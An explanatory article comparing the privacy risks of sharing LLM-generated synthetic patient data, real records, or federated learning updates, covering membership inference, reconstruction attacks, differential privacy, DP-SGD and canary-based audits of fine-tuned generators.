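# Privacy of synthetic data from large language models compared with sharing records or model updates

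## What gets shared, who sees it and what counts as a leak

Synthetic data is artificial data that a model generates to resemble real records. Organisations use it when the real records are too sensitive to share. A hospital, for example, can give outside researchers a set of invented patients whose illnesses and treatments follow the same patterns as those of its actual patients. Large language models (LLMs), which learn to predict the next word from very large amounts of text, can write such records as free text or as rows of a table. The hospital could instead share real records, usually with the names removed, or take part in federated learning, where it keeps its records and sends only updates to a shared model. All three approaches can reveal something about the people in the records. How much they reveal depends on what is shared, who receives it and what counts as a leak.

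Suppose five hospitals want a shared model that uses a patient's clinical notes and lab results to estimate how likely the patient is to return within a month. Each hospital's private records are free-text notes, many per patient, and tables in which each row gives one patient's age, postcode, diagnosis and test values. One hospital has treated a 58-year-old beekeeper for a rare blood disorder, and the notes mention the hives, the village and a drug that few people take.

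### What could leave the hospital

The hospitals could pool their raw records on one machine. The team building the model would lose no information, but anyone with an account on that machine, or able to break into it, could read the beekeeper's whole file.

Removing names first helps less than it seems to. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, separate direct identifiers, such as a passport number, from quasi-identifiers, such as age, sex and postcode. No quasi-identifier identifies a person alone, but a combination may, because the same details appear next to names in public lists such as electoral rolls. Free text is harder to clean than a table because a revealing detail can appear anywhere and in any form. Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy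 Landscape of Synthetic Data*, planted made-up drug names as markers in artificial patient records, then filtered the records for names, addresses and phone numbers. The filter left the drug names in place. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a guide written mostly at Google, recommend this kind of scrubbing as an extra precaution but don't consider it sufficient on its own.

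Federated learning exists so that raw records need not travel at all. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced it at Google with phones in mind. Each participant, or client, keeps its own records. A server sends the current model to the clients. Each client trains that model for a while on local records and sends back a model update, meaning the amount by which each of the model's internal numbers (its weights) has changed. The server combines the updates and the next round begins. If client k holds n_k of the n records in total, and w_k is the model after that client's local training, the new shared model is the weighted average

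w = (n_1/n)·w_1 + (n_2/n)·w_2 + … + (n_K/n)·w_K.

A hospital with 30,000 of the group's 100,000 notes therefore counts for 30% of the result.

McMahan and colleagues note that an update cannot contain more information than the records behind it and will generally contain much less, and that the server can discard it after use. But the clients still have to trust the server to some degree, because an update can be revealing. In a simple model with one weight per vocabulary word, only the words that a user typed produce a non-zero change, so the update shows which words they typed. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that hides individual updates by letting the server see only their sum. A sum over five hospitals hides each update less well than a sum over thousands of phones, but one hospital's update already combines data from many patients, whereas a phone's update usually describes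 one person.

At the end of federated training, every hospital holds the same finished model. A hospital could also train a model alone and share it. A finished model does not contain notes or rows as such, but it may have memorised some, meaning that it has stored details of particular training records as well as general patterns. Anyone who can query the model can try to extract those details.

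The hospital can instead have a model write invented patient records and share only those, keeping the model, called the generator, private or deleting it. Ponomareva and colleagues consider this an advantage because outsiders cannot send carefully chosen queries to a generator they do not have. They argue for synthetic data with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's records can change the output, but the point about access holds without it. *The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model-based attacker, who can query the generator, from a data-based attacker, who sees only the synthetic records. A less discussed drawback is that people can copy a synthetic dataset, post it and keep it for years while attacks improve, whereas a server can delete a model update minutes after it arrives.

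The comparison has three main arms: sending records, sending model updates and sending synthetic data. De-identified records belong in the first arm because they are still records. A trained model doesn't need its own arm because it is either the end product of federated training or an unreleased intermediate step in making synthetic data.

### How a language model writes patients

A hospital could ask an LLM for invented discharge notes without showing it any real ones, and nothing in the hospital's files could then leak. Amin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Phantoms and Disclosures*, note that such data may be good enough for testing whether a computer system can take in records of the right format. It is much less useful to a researcher who wants to know which treatments worked in that hospital. The synthetic records would then have to reflect the hospital's own statistics, so real records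 would have to be used somewhere in the process.

Private records can enter the generator through fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of records. In the version that Meeus and colleagues study, every record has a label, such as the medical specialty of a hospital note. Given a fixed prompt containing the label, the model learns to produce the text of the record. The hospital then runs the same prompts as many times as it likes to sample new notes in the same mix of specialties. By then the model has processed every private record, often several times, and anything it retained is stored in its weights.

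Zhao and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, report that models reproduce a passage more readily the more often it occurs in the training data, even when the copies are only approximate. Hospital files contain many such copies. For example, each time the beekeeper comes in for a monthly visit, somebody pastes the same history into a new note.

In-context generation does not change the model's weights. The hospital puts a handful of real notes into the prompt and asks the model for more like them, so no generator trained on the hospital's notes remains afterward for anyone to steal or query. During the request, though, the model has those notes word for word, and only the instruction and the model's tendencies keep it from copying phrases. The exposure is narrower than in fine-tuning because the beekeeper's note can affect only the output of prompts that contain it. It is also more concentrated,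 because each of those prompts contains few other notes to imitate.

Rewriting also works through the prompt. The model paraphrases private records one at a time, so each synthetic record corresponds to one original. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the input is an artificial patient's record with a name, a birth date in March 1986, a street address in Bedford, Massachusetts, high blood pressure, tooth decay and three medicines, one of which, "Mabsartinib", does not exist. When told only to paraphrase the record and preserve every medical fact, the model wrote a few fluent sentences that kept the name, birth date, address and Mabsartinib intact. When told to substitute plausible fiction for anything rare enough to help identify the patient, it changed the name and birth date, moved the address to Lowell and replaced Mabsartinib with the real drug imatinib, but kept both diagnoses and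 the two common medicines.

The plain paraphrase is synthetic only in the sense that a model wrote it. The careful paraphrase can remove information that researchers need, because the rare detail that could expose a patient may also be the one they are studying. Here it replaced the unusual drug with another, so a count of patients taking the unusual drug would be wrong.

Prompting can expose real records before any synthetic record exists. If the hospital uses a model that runs on a company's servers, the real notes in the prompt go to that company. The hospital has still shared raw records, though with one recipient and presumably under contract. Fine-tuning through a company's service has the same problem. Running the model on the hospital's own machines avoids it.

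Lab tables can go through the same three routes, with each row written out as a line of text, but a person's data is spread differently in tables than in notes. Ponomareva and colleagues observe that work on tables usually assumes one row per person. In notes, one person has many documents and also appears in other people's. For example, a daughter's file may mention her father's blood disorder. A method that protects each note separately can therefore leave the beekeeper exposed, because the same facts recur in his sixty notes and in his daughter's.

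### From membership to reconstruction

Suppose an attacker tries to learn about the beekeeper from what the hospital released. The mildest success is membership inference, in which an attacker who already has all or a good part of a record infers whether it was among the private records used. In attribute inference, the attacker knows some facts (age, village, occupation) and works out a missing one, such as the diagnosis. Re-identification links a record without a name to the person it describes, which connects everything else in the record to that person. Reconstruction recovers all or part of a private record's content from a release that was not supposed to contain it.

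Amin and colleagues look separately for three forms of reconstruction from text: identifying strings that belong to very few people, such as a phone number; rare sequences of words repeated verbatim; and records whose unusual meaning survives in new words. A search for copied strings would miss the third form. For example, "An apiarist in her late fifties with too many platelets" shares almost no words with the original note.

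Researchers test for membership far more than for anything else, although it is the least an attacker could want to learn. They do so because anyone who can pull a patient's note out of a release also knows that the note went in. A release that defeats every membership attack therefore also defeats reconstruction and attribute inference, as Meeus and colleagues point out. A successful membership attack shows only that the private records left a trace, not that anyone could read a note.

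Revealing membership can still do harm on its own. If the hospitals used the records of all their patients, learning that the beekeeper was among them shows that the beekeeper once saw a doctor, but if they used a register of people with HIV, it shows that the beekeeper has HIV.

Studies of common diseases used to publish pooled statistics, which describe whole groups of patients and contain no individual data. In *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) found that these statistics were enough to assess whether a given person, or a relative, had taken part. The US National Institutes of Health, which ran large public databases of such statistics, explained in a fact sheet that the method could pick out one person's profile in a mixture of 1,000 or more if the attacker already had at least 10,000 genetic markers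 from that person (NIH, 2008). The attacker could then learn, for example, whether the person belonged to the disease group or the healthy comparison group. The agency knew of no misuse, but on 25 August, four days before the paper appeared, it took the files off its public sites and made researchers apply for access. It described this as a pre-emptive step in its data-sharing policy of that month. The Wellcome Trust and the Broad Institute withdrew similar files.

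Jebreel and colleagues think the worry about membership has since grown out of proportion. They argue that most datasets are samples, so an attacker who knows a few facts about a target cannot be sure that a matching record belongs to the target rather than to somebody else who shares those facts. The target can therefore plausibly deny being in the data. If a dataset covers everybody, as a census does, membership is not a secret.

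This is a good argument about a model trained on a sample of general patients, but it is weaker for a disease register. Even if a register covers everyone with the disease, membership is still secret because outsiders do not know who has it. Jebreel and colleagues partly grant this, since they list revealing membership in a sensitive group, such as an addiction programme, as a possible violation in itself. Their review is also about classifiers, and a generator that writes out whole records gives an attacker more information to use.

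### Facts about one person and facts about everyone

Some of what people can learn about the beekeeper from a release is not a leak. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) made this argument in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, during a dispute over privacy protection in the 2020 US census. Medical studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, so someone who hears that Mr. S smokes can conclude that he has a raised risk. The studies did not violate his privacy, because their conclusion would stand if he had never been born. Critics of the census had shown that the protected figures could still help someone guess people's ethnicity from their surnames and addresses. Bun and colleagues saw this as evidence that the figures were still useful, not as a breach of privacy.

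It is easy to make the same mistake with any test that compares an attacker's beliefs before and after a release. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that this measure counts all general knowledge as a violation. A better test compares the actual release with what would have been released without the beekeeper's records. If the synthetic notes show that a drug lowers platelet counts, and would have shown it without those records, nothing has leaked, even if the beekeeper's neighbour draws conclusions about the beekeeper from them.

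This distinction is harder to draw for rare conditions. If the beekeeper is the only patient in five hospitals with a particular combination of disorder and drug, a generator that faithfully reproduces that combination is reproducing one person's data. Useful synthetic data is therefore harder to make safe for rare diseases than for high blood pressure.

A generator that has learned the local area code will occasionally produce a real person's phone number by chance, possibly that of someone whose record it was never given. Amin and colleagues call such a match a phantom disclosure. To tell leakage from chance, one has to compare people whose records went into the generator with people whose records did not.

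### How to score an attack

The usual experiment tests whether an attacker can tell if a record was used to train a model. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a game. One party trains a model on a set of records, then tosses a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from that set (a member) or a fresh one from the same source (a non-member). The attacker has to say which it is. In practice, attackers give higher scores to records they think are members, and label every record above some threshold a member. The true-positive rate is the share of members they label as members, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members they label as members. Lowering the threshold raises both.

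AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, summarizes an attack's performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If three members score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and three non-members score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the member scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. An attacker who wants no false positives must set the threshold above 0.7, which identifies one of the three members.

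Carlini and colleagues object to AUC and average accuracy because averages can hide serious harm to a few people. They imagine one attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses blindly about the rest, and another that is right about anybody 50.05% of the time. The two have the same average accuracy, but the second is useless, while the first seriously harms the people it identifies. Their real example is a simple attack on an image classifier that guesses a record was in the training data if the model's error on it is small. The attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of records about which it was most confident, which is worse than chance.

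They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. The threshold is a matter of convention. They favour 0.1% or less, but many papers use 1%, including *ReCaLL* (2024), which presents a membership attack on language models. At 1%, the attacker wrongly labels one in a hundred non-members as members.

Such a figure still does not tell anyone how far to believe an accusation. That depends on how many of the candidates are members in the first place. Jebreel and colleagues use this formula, where p is the share of members among the candidates, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate:

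share of accusations that are right = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR).

Take an attack that finds 8% of members at 1% false positives, and suppose that 1,000 patients' records went into the release.

| Candidates the attacker considers | Share who are members | Members accused | Non-members accused | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 in 2 | 80 | 10 | 89% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
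| 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 80 | 990 | 7% |

The attack is the same in every row, and an accusation always multiplies the odds of membership by eight (8% divided by 1%). This raises even odds to 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%, but membership remains unlikely if the starting odds are very low.

Which row applies depends on the attacker, and researchers disagree about it. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, regard the even split as unrealistic. Their example is an epidemic, in which the members are the patients admitted to a hospital with symptoms and the candidates are the rest of the city. Jebreel and colleagues count an attack as reliable only if at least 95% of its accusations are right when one candidate in ten is a member. With a true-positive rate of 8%, that would require a false-positive rate of about 0.05%, or roughly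 one wrong accusation per 2,100 non-members.

But some attackers do have even odds. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) describes an attacker who knows that a person took part in one of two medical studies, on two different conditions, but not which. In the beekeeper's case, an insurer who runs the attack on everyone in the county is in the bottom row of the table and will mostly accuse the wrong people. A colleague who has seen the beekeeper walk into a building with two clinics is in the top row.

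## What can be proved about leakage

A failed attack proves little about privacy, because a better attack may succeed later. A privacy proof limits how much any attack can reveal, including attacks not yet invented, as long as its assumptions hold.

### Sampling from a fine-tuned model

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a generator on its notes, samples synthetic notes from it and shares only those. There is a short proof that this reveals no more than sharing the generator would. It has three premises:

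- The real notes influence the generator only through the weights that fine-tuning changes.
- Sampling depends only on those weights, on random numbers and on prompts that would be the same whatever the notes contained.
- Nobody consults the real notes again before the release.

If all three hold, someone who stole the generator could produce synthetic notes exactly as the hospital does, and any attack on the hospital's synthetic notes would work equally well on the thief's. The synthetic notes therefore cannot reveal more about the records than the generator does. This is the post-processing argument. Further processing adds no information about the records unless it uses the records again.

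The premises are easy to break by accident. In the fine-tuning method that Meeus and colleagues study, the prompts follow the real mix of medical specialties, so the number of notes per specialty reaches the release without passing through the weights. This leaks little unless a specialty has very few patients. Staff might also compare the synthetic notes with the real ones and delete close copies. This probably does more good than harm, but the deletions depend on the real notes, so the argument no longer covers the remaining notes.

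Even if its premises hold, the argument does not show that synthetic notes reveal little, because a generator that has memorised the beekeeper's history can print it in a sample. The argument ranks synthetic notes against model updates only if the hospitals train the generator itself by federated learning and then sample from it. The final generator then depends on the records only through the updates, so the synthetic notes cannot reveal more than all the updates together. If five hospitals instead train a readmission model together, their updates come from a different model, trained for a different purpose, and may reveal more or less than a generator that has learned to write whole notes.

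Mathematicians have worked out how much less synthetic samples reveal than the generator itself only for very simple generators. *Privacy Amplification Through Synthetic Data* (Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues, 2025) studies linear generators, which multiply an input by a table of learned weights. If the attacker chooses the input, as a user of an online model chooses the prompt, a single synthetic record can leak as much as the whole model in the worst case. If the inputs are random and stay secret, a small number of records leaks less. *Privacy Amplification Persists under Unlimited Synthetic Data Release* (Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues, 2026) proves that this advantage can persist however many records are released. Unlimited samples reveal how the columns of the data vary together, but many different sets of weights produce the same pattern, so the attacker cannot tell which set the generator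 has. For some datasets, however, the advantage shrinks to nothing, so a hospital can't count on it without knowing more about its own case. A language model is also much more complicated than a linear generator.

The post-processing argument fails for rewriting and in-context generation because the hospital's notes are in the prompt, even though the model's weights contain nothing about them. The same reasoning then shows only that the output reveals no more than the notes themselves, which is also true of an exact copy. Amin and colleagues mention methods that put private records in the prompt but perturb the model's choice of words to limit what any record can contribute. These methods need their own privacy proof.

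### A limit on every attack

To prove that a release reveals little, one has to limit how much any record can affect it. Differential privacy does this by comparing two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains one more record. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair, in either order, and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

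M could be the training run that produces the generator, or the whole process that turns real notes into synthetic ones. If ε and δ are both 0, the output has the same distribution with or without the record. Ponomareva and colleagues call a guarantee strong if ε is under 1 and reasonable if it is under 10. The δ term allows for rare failures. A procedure that published the entire dataset with probability δ, and otherwise published nothing, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0, so practitioners usually keep δ below one divided by the number of records.

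The definition leads directly to a limit on membership attacks. Let S be the set of all outputs that would make an attacker accuse the beekeeper of being in the data. If the beekeeper's record was used, the probability of an output in S is the attack's true-positive rate. If it was not, the probability of an output in S is the false-positive rate. Putting these into the definition gives

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

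In *That which we call private* (2019), Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues use this inequality to judge real attacks. The inequality holds no matter how much computing power the attacker has, and even if the attacker knows every other record in the dataset.

At a false-positive rate of 1% and ε = 1, an attack can identify at most about 2.7% of members, because the limit is the false-positive rate times e^ε, and a typical δ of 0.00001 adds almost nothing. At ε = 2 the limit is 7.4%. It reaches 100% at about ε = 4.6, and above that the formula sets no limit (at ε = 10 it gives 22,026%). The factor e^ε also limits how much an accusation can change the odds that a record was used. With ε = 1, a colleague who initially thinks it equally likely that the beekeeper's record was or wasn't used can become at most 73% sure that it was.

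Post-processing also preserves differential privacy. If the generator satisfies the definition, the hospital can sample any number of notes, and recipients can train any number of models on them, without weakening the guarantee. But the guarantee covers only the hospital's records. If the base model had already been trained on a local newspaper story about the beekeeper's illness, it could write about the illness whatever the value of ε.

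The definition also applies beyond synthetic data. Hospitals can add noise to the updates they send in federated learning, and the same inequality then limits attacks on those updates. A fair comparison of the two approaches would use the same ε and δ for both and measure how useful the results are.

### One note or one person

The definition compares data sets that differ by one record, so the guarantee depends on what counts as a record. If each note is a record, the procedure limits what one note can change. Removing the beekeeper's sixty notes one at a time takes sixty steps, and each step can multiply a probability by up to e^ε, so the limit for all sixty is 60ε. With ε = 1 per note, the beekeeper's protection as a person is ε = 60, which is too weak to rule out anything in practice. A diagnosis that appears in every note is therefore much less protected than a remark that appears in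 one.

The remedy is to count everything about a person as one record. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend this or something stronger wherever possible. The hospital must then know which notes belong to whom, and it usually limits how many notes each patient can contribute and discards the rest. In practice the guarantee covers each file number, so the stated ε doubles for a patient with two file numbers, and for a fact that appears in both the beekeeper's file and the daughter's.

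The unit could also be a whole hospital, so that nobody could tell whether it had taken part, but five hospitals are far too few for that. Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning a language model with differential privacy takes at least tens of thousands of units. In a table with one row per person, protecting each row protects each person, but a table of lab results with one row per blood test has the same problem as the notes.

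An ε means little without its unit, and its meaning also depends on which datasets the definition compares. Some definitions compare a dataset with the same dataset missing one record, and others compare datasets in which one record is replaced by another. A replacement is a removal plus an addition, so the same ε gives about twice as strong a guarantee under the replacement definition.

### Training with noise

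The usual way to fine-tune a generator with differential privacy is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary training takes a batch of records, calculates the gradient, which is the direction in which to change the weights to reduce the model's error, and takes a small step in that direction. DP-SGD changes each round as follows:

1. Draw a batch at random, including each of the N records with probability B/N, where B is the intended batch size.
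2. Calculate a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length is more than a fixed number C, shrink it to length C.
4. Add the clipped gradients together, then add random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum. Divide by B.
5. Change the weights by a small step and repeat for T rounds.

Suppose the clipping limit C is 1. The gradient of a routine note about high blood pressure might have length 0.4 and pass unchanged, while the gradient of the beekeeper's unusual note has length 7 and shrinks to length 1. No note can now move the sum by more than 1, and the noise hides a change of that size. If a thousand notes push a weight in the same direction, their pushes add up while the noise stays the same, so the model still learns what those notes have in common. It learns rare facts badly, so it may work less well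 for patients with cases like the beekeeper's. For person-level protection, the hospital clips the combined gradient of all of a person's notes.

Clipping without noise gives no privacy guarantee. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned four small models on data in which email addresses and phone numbers appeared up to 50 times each. They then prompted the models with the text that came before each address or number. With clipping alone, they recovered at least half of the values repeated 20 times from one model, and at least half of those repeated 50 times from two others.

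Each round reveals a little about the records, so the total ε grows with the number of rounds. The total is hard to calculate, and different methods can give very different values. Erlingsson and colleagues analysed one training run of a simple classifier in several ways. Adding up the privacy loss of each round gave ε = 8,421, while a newer method gave ε = 10. The model and the noise were the same in both analyses, so the actual leakage was too. A reported ε is therefore an upper bound on leakage, and a better analysis can lower it without any change to the model.

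DP-SGD takes a lot of compute because standard software is slow at calculating a separate gradient for each record, and the noise requires larger batches and often more rounds. The guarantee also covers more than the hospital releases. It would hold even if an attacker saw the weights after every round, and someone who sees only the synthetic notes sees much less than that.

### Letting the records vote

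*Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 3* (Lin, Baltrusaitis and colleagues, 2025) describes and extends Private Evolution, a method that never trains the model on the private records or puts them in a prompt. The model first writes a set of random candidates, such as invented discharge notes. Each private record counts as a vote for the candidate most similar to it. The hospital adds noise to the vote counts, draws candidates in proportion to the noisy counts, and asks the model to write variations of them. After several rounds, the latest candidates become the synthetic data.

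The records affect the output only through the votes. One more record adds one vote per round, which the noise can hide, and the rest is post-processing. The method can use a commercial model on a company's servers, since the company sees only invented notes and choices based on noisy counts. Lin and colleagues report that for text the method can be up to 66 times as efficient as training-based ones, and they cite federated systems that use it.

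The method's weakness is that voting can only select among outputs the model can generate. In a test at ε = 1, a model trained on ordinary photographs produced poor images of handwritten digits, and a classifier trained on those images recognised only 27.9% of real digits. Replacing the model with a conventional image-generating program raised this to 89.1%. A hospital that specialises in an unusual disease might have the same problem if the public model has learned little about how the hospital's doctors write.

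### Too many accurate answers

A more general result limits every approach. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, asked how accurately one can answer questions about a dataset before an attacker can rebuild it. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the result with a table of n people in which the attacker knows everything except one yes-or-no column, such as whether each person has a blood disorder. Without naming anyone, the attacker may ask how many people with certain known characteristics have the disorder, and gets answers that are wrong by at most αn people.

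Suppose first that the attacker can ask all 2^n questions of this kind, and then fills in the column in any way that is within αn of every answer. This guess is wrong about at most 4αn people. If it were wrong about more, it would either miss more than 2αn people who have the disorder or assign the disorder to more than 2αn people who don't. In the first case, one question asked how many of exactly the missed people have the disorder. The true count is more than 2αn, and the count under the guess is zero. But both counts are within αn of the answer, so they can't differ by more than 2αn. The second case works the same way. If the answers are off by at most 5% of n, the attacker gets at least 80% of the column right.

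Dinur and Nissim also found a practical version of the attack, since nobody can ask 2^n questions about a real hospital. The attacker asks a number of random questions proportional to n and solves for the secret column with a standard optimisation method. This recovers nearly everyone's secret if the errors are well below √n. For 10,000 patients, √n is 100, so the attack works if the answers are off by far fewer than 100 patients. The questions can be ordinary counts over a few columns.

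Releasing a synthetic table answers all such questions at once, because anyone can count its rows. Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* that no synthetic dataset can guarantee accurate results for every analysis and also protect the people in the original data. Even accurate counts for all pairs of columns can reveal too much. Using artificial rows does not prevent the attack, because it needs only the totals.

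Sampling error gives some protection. Even if a generator had learned every proportion in the original table exactly, a synthetic table of the same length would be off by about √n/2 on a count that covers half the patients, which is roughly the error at which the practical attack begins to fail. A table a hundred times as long would estimate the same count with about a tenth of that error. The length of a release therefore affects this protection, although it doesn't change the formal guarantee of a differentially private generator, because sampling from the generator is post-processing.

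The theorem applies to real systems. Nissim (2018), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, reports a successful attack of this type on Diffix, a commercial system built to answer statistical questions without exposing individuals. *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data* (2023) extends the method to synthetic tables by treating the difference between real and synthetic counts as the noise.

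*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) correctly objects that the theorem does not mean every database can be uniquely reconstructed. The theorem applies only when answers are accurate to within a fixed error, and an LLM that writes plausible but statistically inaccurate notes may never provide such answers. The theorem therefore does not show that any particular synthetic dataset is unsafe. It does refute the promise, which Kulynych and colleagues quote from vendors, that synthetic data can be as useful as the original and still preserve privacy. Preventing reconstruction of the whole database does not make a release safe. For example, a hospital that published the real records of a random half of its patients would fully expose those patients, even though nobody could reconstruct the other half's records.

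A hospital can instead decide in advance which questions matter. The US Census Bureau did this for 2020, publishing noisy data designed to be accurate for selected uses such as drawing electoral districts. The European Health Data Space, a scheme for reusing health records across borders, has the opposite aim of serving researchers whose questions nobody knows yet. Kulynych and colleagues point out that if the recipients know their question, the hospital can share the answer, such as a summary statistic or a trained model. Federated learning has this advantage when the hospitals want only a readmission model. Synthetic data is worth its extra risk or inaccuracy only if it is useful for things the hospitals did not plan.

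### Whether a large ε means anything

Organisations that want accurate answers to many questions tend to choose a large ε. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, call the theoretical guarantee at ε = 7 or more "essentially vacuous". At ε = 7 and δ = 0, if a coin toss decides whether a record is included in the data, the guarantee allows an attacker to guess correctly 99.9% of the time. Yet companies use such values, and known attacks on the resulting models mostly do badly.

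Part of the explanation is that one (ε, δ) pair describes the worst procedure that could satisfy it, and DP-SGD is much better than that. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, propose reporting a different number, μ. An attacker facing a procedure with a given μ does no better than someone who sees one random draw and must say which of two bell curves it came from, when their centres are μ standard deviations apart. They show that this describes DP-SGD almost exactly at practical settings. At δ = 0.00001, ε = 10 corresponds to μ = 2, and the limits at 1% false positives become much tighter:

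| ε | Most members an attack can find, by the general formula | The same, for Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 55% | 8.0% |
| 8 | no limit | 26% |
| 10 | no limit | 37% |

The bounds in the last column are still proved and still assume an attacker who knows every other record. They also limit attacks more harmful than membership inference. If an attacker has a 1% chance of guessing the beekeeper's diagnosis before the release, the chance afterward is at most 37% at ε = 10. Whether 37% is acceptable is a separate question. Gomez and colleagues calculate μ = 2.7 for the algorithm behind the 2020 census figures, which would allow the same attacker's chance to rise to about 65%.

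Lowy and colleagues offer a second explanation, that real attackers know less. In their model, the attacker knows a pool of people from which the hospital drew half at random, but is not certain which of them were included. For one standard method of adding randomness, an ε of 7.5 then protected some populations as well as 0.1 would. The advantage was smaller when the data were more spread out and contained outliers, such as the beekeeper.

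An audit runs an attack on a real model and uses the attack's success rate to calculate a minimum for ε, which must be at least ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate). For example, an attack that finds 8% of members at 1% false positives proves that ε is at least 2.1. Using a similar formula, Erlingsson and colleagues measured a minimum of only 0.04 for a classifier with a guaranteed ε of 10, and 0.05 for one with a guaranteed ε of 100. But they used simple attacks and describe these minimums as loose.

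Better audits find more leakage. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) audited GPT-2, a small and old language model, after fine-tuning on company emails at ε = 4 and ε = 8. When the training changed all the weights, the audit mostly measured values above 1, which is much closer to the guarantee. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell and Andrew (2026) strengthened the tests further with better planted records. They also audited synthetic data directly, by fine-tuning a second model on it and checking that model for traces of the planted records.

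The gap between proof and measurement is widest for repeated facts. When Noor and colleagues trained their four models with DP-SGD at ε = 5 per example, they extracted none of the planted addresses and phone numbers, even those repeated 50 times, for which the formal limit is ε = 250. But they searched the output of small models for complete values, and an attacker needs much less than that to establish membership. Amin and colleagues note that an audit can disprove a claim of safety but cannot prove one. At ε = 10, a hospital has a proof that an attack will miss at least 63% of members at 1% false positives. If it expects attackers to do much worse than that, it is relying on the results of attacks that people have tried so far.

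## Experiments that plant marked records in the training text

One way to get known members and comparable non-members for testing an attack is to plant artificial or borrowed records, called canaries, in the training data. The tester does the following:

1. Prepare a large number of canaries, such as 1,000 invented notes.
2. Toss a coin for each canary and add it to the training data if the coin lands heads.
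3. Fine-tune the generator on the mixture and sample synthetic records from it.
4. Run an attack that scores every canary without access to the coin tosses.
5. Check how well the scores separate the planted canaries from the omitted ones.

The planted and unplanted canaries differ only by coin toss, so if the planted ones score higher by more than chance allows, the training data left a trace in the output. One fine-tuning run tests hundreds of canaries. The tester can plant several copies of each canary to see how repetition affects leakage, without exposing any real patient further.

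### Film reviews and news stories

Meeus and colleagues ran this experiment on two public datasets, SST-2 (43,296 excerpts from film reviews, labelled positive or negative) and AG News (120,000 news articles, labelled by topic). They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an openly available language model, for one pass through the data using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones. They then prompted the model with phrases such as "This is a news article about Sport:" and sampled as many synthetic records as there were real ones.

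The synthetic records were good substitutes for the real ones. A classifier trained only on synthetic reviews labelled 91.5% of real reviews correctly, compared with 92.3% for one trained on real reviews. For news, the figures were 90.0% and 94.4%. The measured leakage therefore comes from data that somebody might want to release.

Each test used 1,000 canaries of 30 or 50 words. About half were planted in the training text, with 12 copies of each. Some canaries were real sentences held out from the same collection, and others were text that Mistral-7B wrote with unusually random word choices.

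An attacker who can query the generator checks the probability it assigns to the canary's text. An attacker who has only the synthetic records must estimate that probability from them. The best method was to count how often pairs of neighbouring words from the canary occurred in the records.

Both attackers need a baseline, because a sentence full of stock phrases scores well against any collection of reviews. Meeus and colleagues therefore fine-tuned four reference models in the same way as the target, with each canary in the training data of only two. The final score is the canary's score against the target divided by its average score against the four reference models. As a deliberate worst case, they assumed an attacker who has the private records, the training settings and the prompts, and lacks only the knowledge of which canaries went into the target's training data.

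| Collection | Canaries | AUC, querying the model | AUC, synthetic text only | Found at 1% false positives, querying the model | Found at 1% false positives, synthetic text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Real sentences | 0.91 | 0.74 | 15% | 10% |
| Film reviews | Unusual text | over 0.99 | 0.62 | 97% | 4% |
| News | Real sentences | over 0.99 | 0.68 | 94% | 5% |
| News | Unusual text | over 0.99 | 0.65 | 96% | 5% |

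The synthetic text leaked information about the canaries, but much less than the model did. Meeus and colleagues measured the difference by varying how many copies of each canary they planted. For film reviews, a canary planted 16 times was about as exposed through the synthetic text as one planted twice was to someone with access to the model. At low false-positive rates, it was only as exposed as one planted once. The news results were similar, so a canary needed 8 to 16 times as many copies to be equally exposed through the text.

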